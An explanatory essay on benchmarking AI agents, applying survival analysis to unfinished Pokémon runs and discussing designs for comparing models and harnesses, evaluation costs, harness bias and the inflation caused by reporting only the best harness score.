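Opus 4.5 had played Pokémon Red for at least 230,000 steps without finishing when Hershey reset the game for Opus 4.6. That count is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the completion time. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) defines right-censored data as cases where only a lower bound on the time of an event is known. It lists the time an algorithm takes to finish among the uses of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that handles such data.

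Let $T$ be the time at which a run would finish and $C$ the time at which the operator would stop it. The record contains

$$\tilde{T} = \min(T, C)$$

and a note of which came first. Suppose an operator has six runs of one model. Three finish, after 200, 300 and 360 hours. A new release stops one at 240 hours, and the other two are still going at 400 hours, when the operator ends the test.

Leaving out the unfinished runs gives an average of 287 hours, which is too low because slow runs are the most likely to be cut off. Counting the stopping times as finishing times gives 317 hours, which is also too low.

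The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the share of runs that would still be unfinished at time $t$:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of runs that finish at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still under way just before it. At 200 hours, one of six runs finishes, which leaves 5/6, or 83%, unfinished. The run that stopped at 240 hours is counted among those six but drops out afterward, so at 300 hours one of four finishes and the estimated unfinished share falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5%. At 360 hours, one of three finishes and the share falls to 42%. Since this is the first time it drops below half, the estimated median is 360 hours, compared with 300 for the finished runs alone.

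An average completion time may not exist, since some agents would never finish. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem, the restricted mean survival time, in a study where each run lasted at most 20 steps. It is the area under the curve up to a fixed limit. For the six runs and a limit of 400 hours, it is

$$200 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.833 + 60 \times 0.625 + 40 \times 0.417 \approx 338 \text{ hours}$$

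so an agent would spend about 338 of the first 400 hours playing before it finished or time ran out. Two models can be compared this way if the limit is the same for both. Button presses work as well as hours.

All this assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how it was going. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which sets limits on agent runs within a budget, formally requires $C$ to be independent of $T$, given what is known about the task and the run so far. Its method meets this condition by design. Stopping at a new model's release probably meets it too, because Anthropic doesn't schedule releases around the progress of a Pokémon run. But an operator who lets promising runs continue and resets hopeless ones violates it, which makes the curve look too good. Fixing the stopping rule in advance avoids this, for example by ending every run one week after the next release.

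Survival analysis can't do much with a single run per model. If that run is interrupted, the survival curve stays flat at 100% and gives only a lower bound on the finishing time, though that bound can still settle a comparison between two runs. Quantum Zeitgeist gave a lower and a higher figure for Gemini 3 Pro's advantage in the Crystal race. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unfinished run can support the lower figure, at least twice as fast, but not the higher one.

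### Which design answers which question

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models: testing them all in one fixed harness, or testing every model in each of several harnesses. Buyers and viewers often have other questions, which need other designs.

| Question | Design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent do this at all? | One well-documented run | How often it would succeed |
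| Which model does better under the same conditions? | Several models in one fixed harness | Whether the order holds in another harness |
| Which product should I use? | Each model in its best harness, on the same tasks | Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit |
| How much of this year's gain comes from the new harness? | An anchor run, preferably with several old models | Whether the new model gains as much from it |
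| Why do two agents differ? | A crossed design | Whether other models and harnesses behave the same way |
| Does one feature help? | The same model and harness release, with and without it | Whether it helps other models |

The comparison between products, where each model runs in its best harness, is the easiest to get wrong. The report must state how much effort testers put into finding each harness, and they should choose it using different tasks from those in the final test. Otherwise a product could score higher just because its testers searched harder for a good harness.

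Researchers often emphasise a weaker comparison than the best one in their paper. Of the 226 experiments in Baltes and Treude's audit that compared harnesses, 191 included at least one comparison in which only the harness changed. But 115 included one in which the model changed too, and in 50 of those the researchers attributed a difference to their whole system. Most of the 50 also had a cleaner comparison in the same paper.

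### What it costs

Recording the details costs almost nothing, but extra runs can be expensive. A two-by-two grid with three runs per cell requires 12 runs. Reaching the first badge cost $65 in qingze's Fable 5 run, so 12 such runs would cost about $780. Based on estimates from the same run, 12 whole games would cost somewhere between $6,000 and $70,000. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a company that cites the result in a product launch can.

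Testing only some combinations of harness features costs less. Baltes and Treude plan to test five features, each either on or off, which gives 32 possible combinations. They will run only 16, chosen so that they can still estimate each feature's effect and the interaction between every pair. This design assumes that interactions among three or more features have no effect.

Comparing harnesses also takes engineering time. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects nine harnesses to 23 benchmarks through a common interface. Each harness and each benchmark needs one adapter, so 32 adapters replace 207 separate connections. The model calls still cost the same. The adapters also become part of what is being tested, so they need version numbers too.

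A tester with a small budget should answer a narrower question. Iacono thinks a full rerun after every release is often unnecessary, and a few saved games or an anchor run on part of the task may be enough.

### Harnesses that suit some models better

Any fixed harness favours some models. Zhang and colleagues concede this and want reports to disclose the harness whether or not it is the same for every model. Disclosure lets readers see the bias but doesn't correct the scores for it.

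Baltes and Treude propose a shared reference harness. It must be open-source, work with both open-weight and commercial models, and let researchers fix the exact release and add separately versioned extensions. Six of the 11 harnesses they examined meet all four requirements, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Qwen Code, which come from model developers. Meeting the requirements therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a harness can accept every model and still work best with the ones its developer trained for it.

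Running both models in a second harness, built by someone else, is a better safeguard. The ranking is more credible if their order stays the same, and if it changes, the report should say that the ranking depends on the harness.

### Choosing the harness after seeing the scores

A tester can also try many harnesses, report only the best result, and fill in a complete and accurate Harness Card for it. Zhang and colleagues list this among their open questions and acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent it.

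Reporting only the highest score from several harnesses can raise a result considerably, even if none of the harnesses is better than the others. Suppose a company tries five equally good ones, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Every entry on the card would be correct, but the highest score will on average be about 2.3 points above the true value, a difference roughly as large as many of the leads that companies announce.

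The best protection is to publicly state the harness, the number of runs and the rule for deciding the result before the test. In the ComtradeBench study, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) preregistered these details for one experiment, but then used another harness and outcome measure in the main run. They disclosed the change, did not count the run as a test of the original hypothesis, and repeated the experiment as originally planned. Preregistration made the change visible and gave them a reason to repeat the experiment.

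A company with no such plan can still report how many harnesses it tried and all of their scores. Outsiders can't check that number, but they can run the published harness on new tasks, where a lead that came from picking the luckiest of five scores should mostly disappear.
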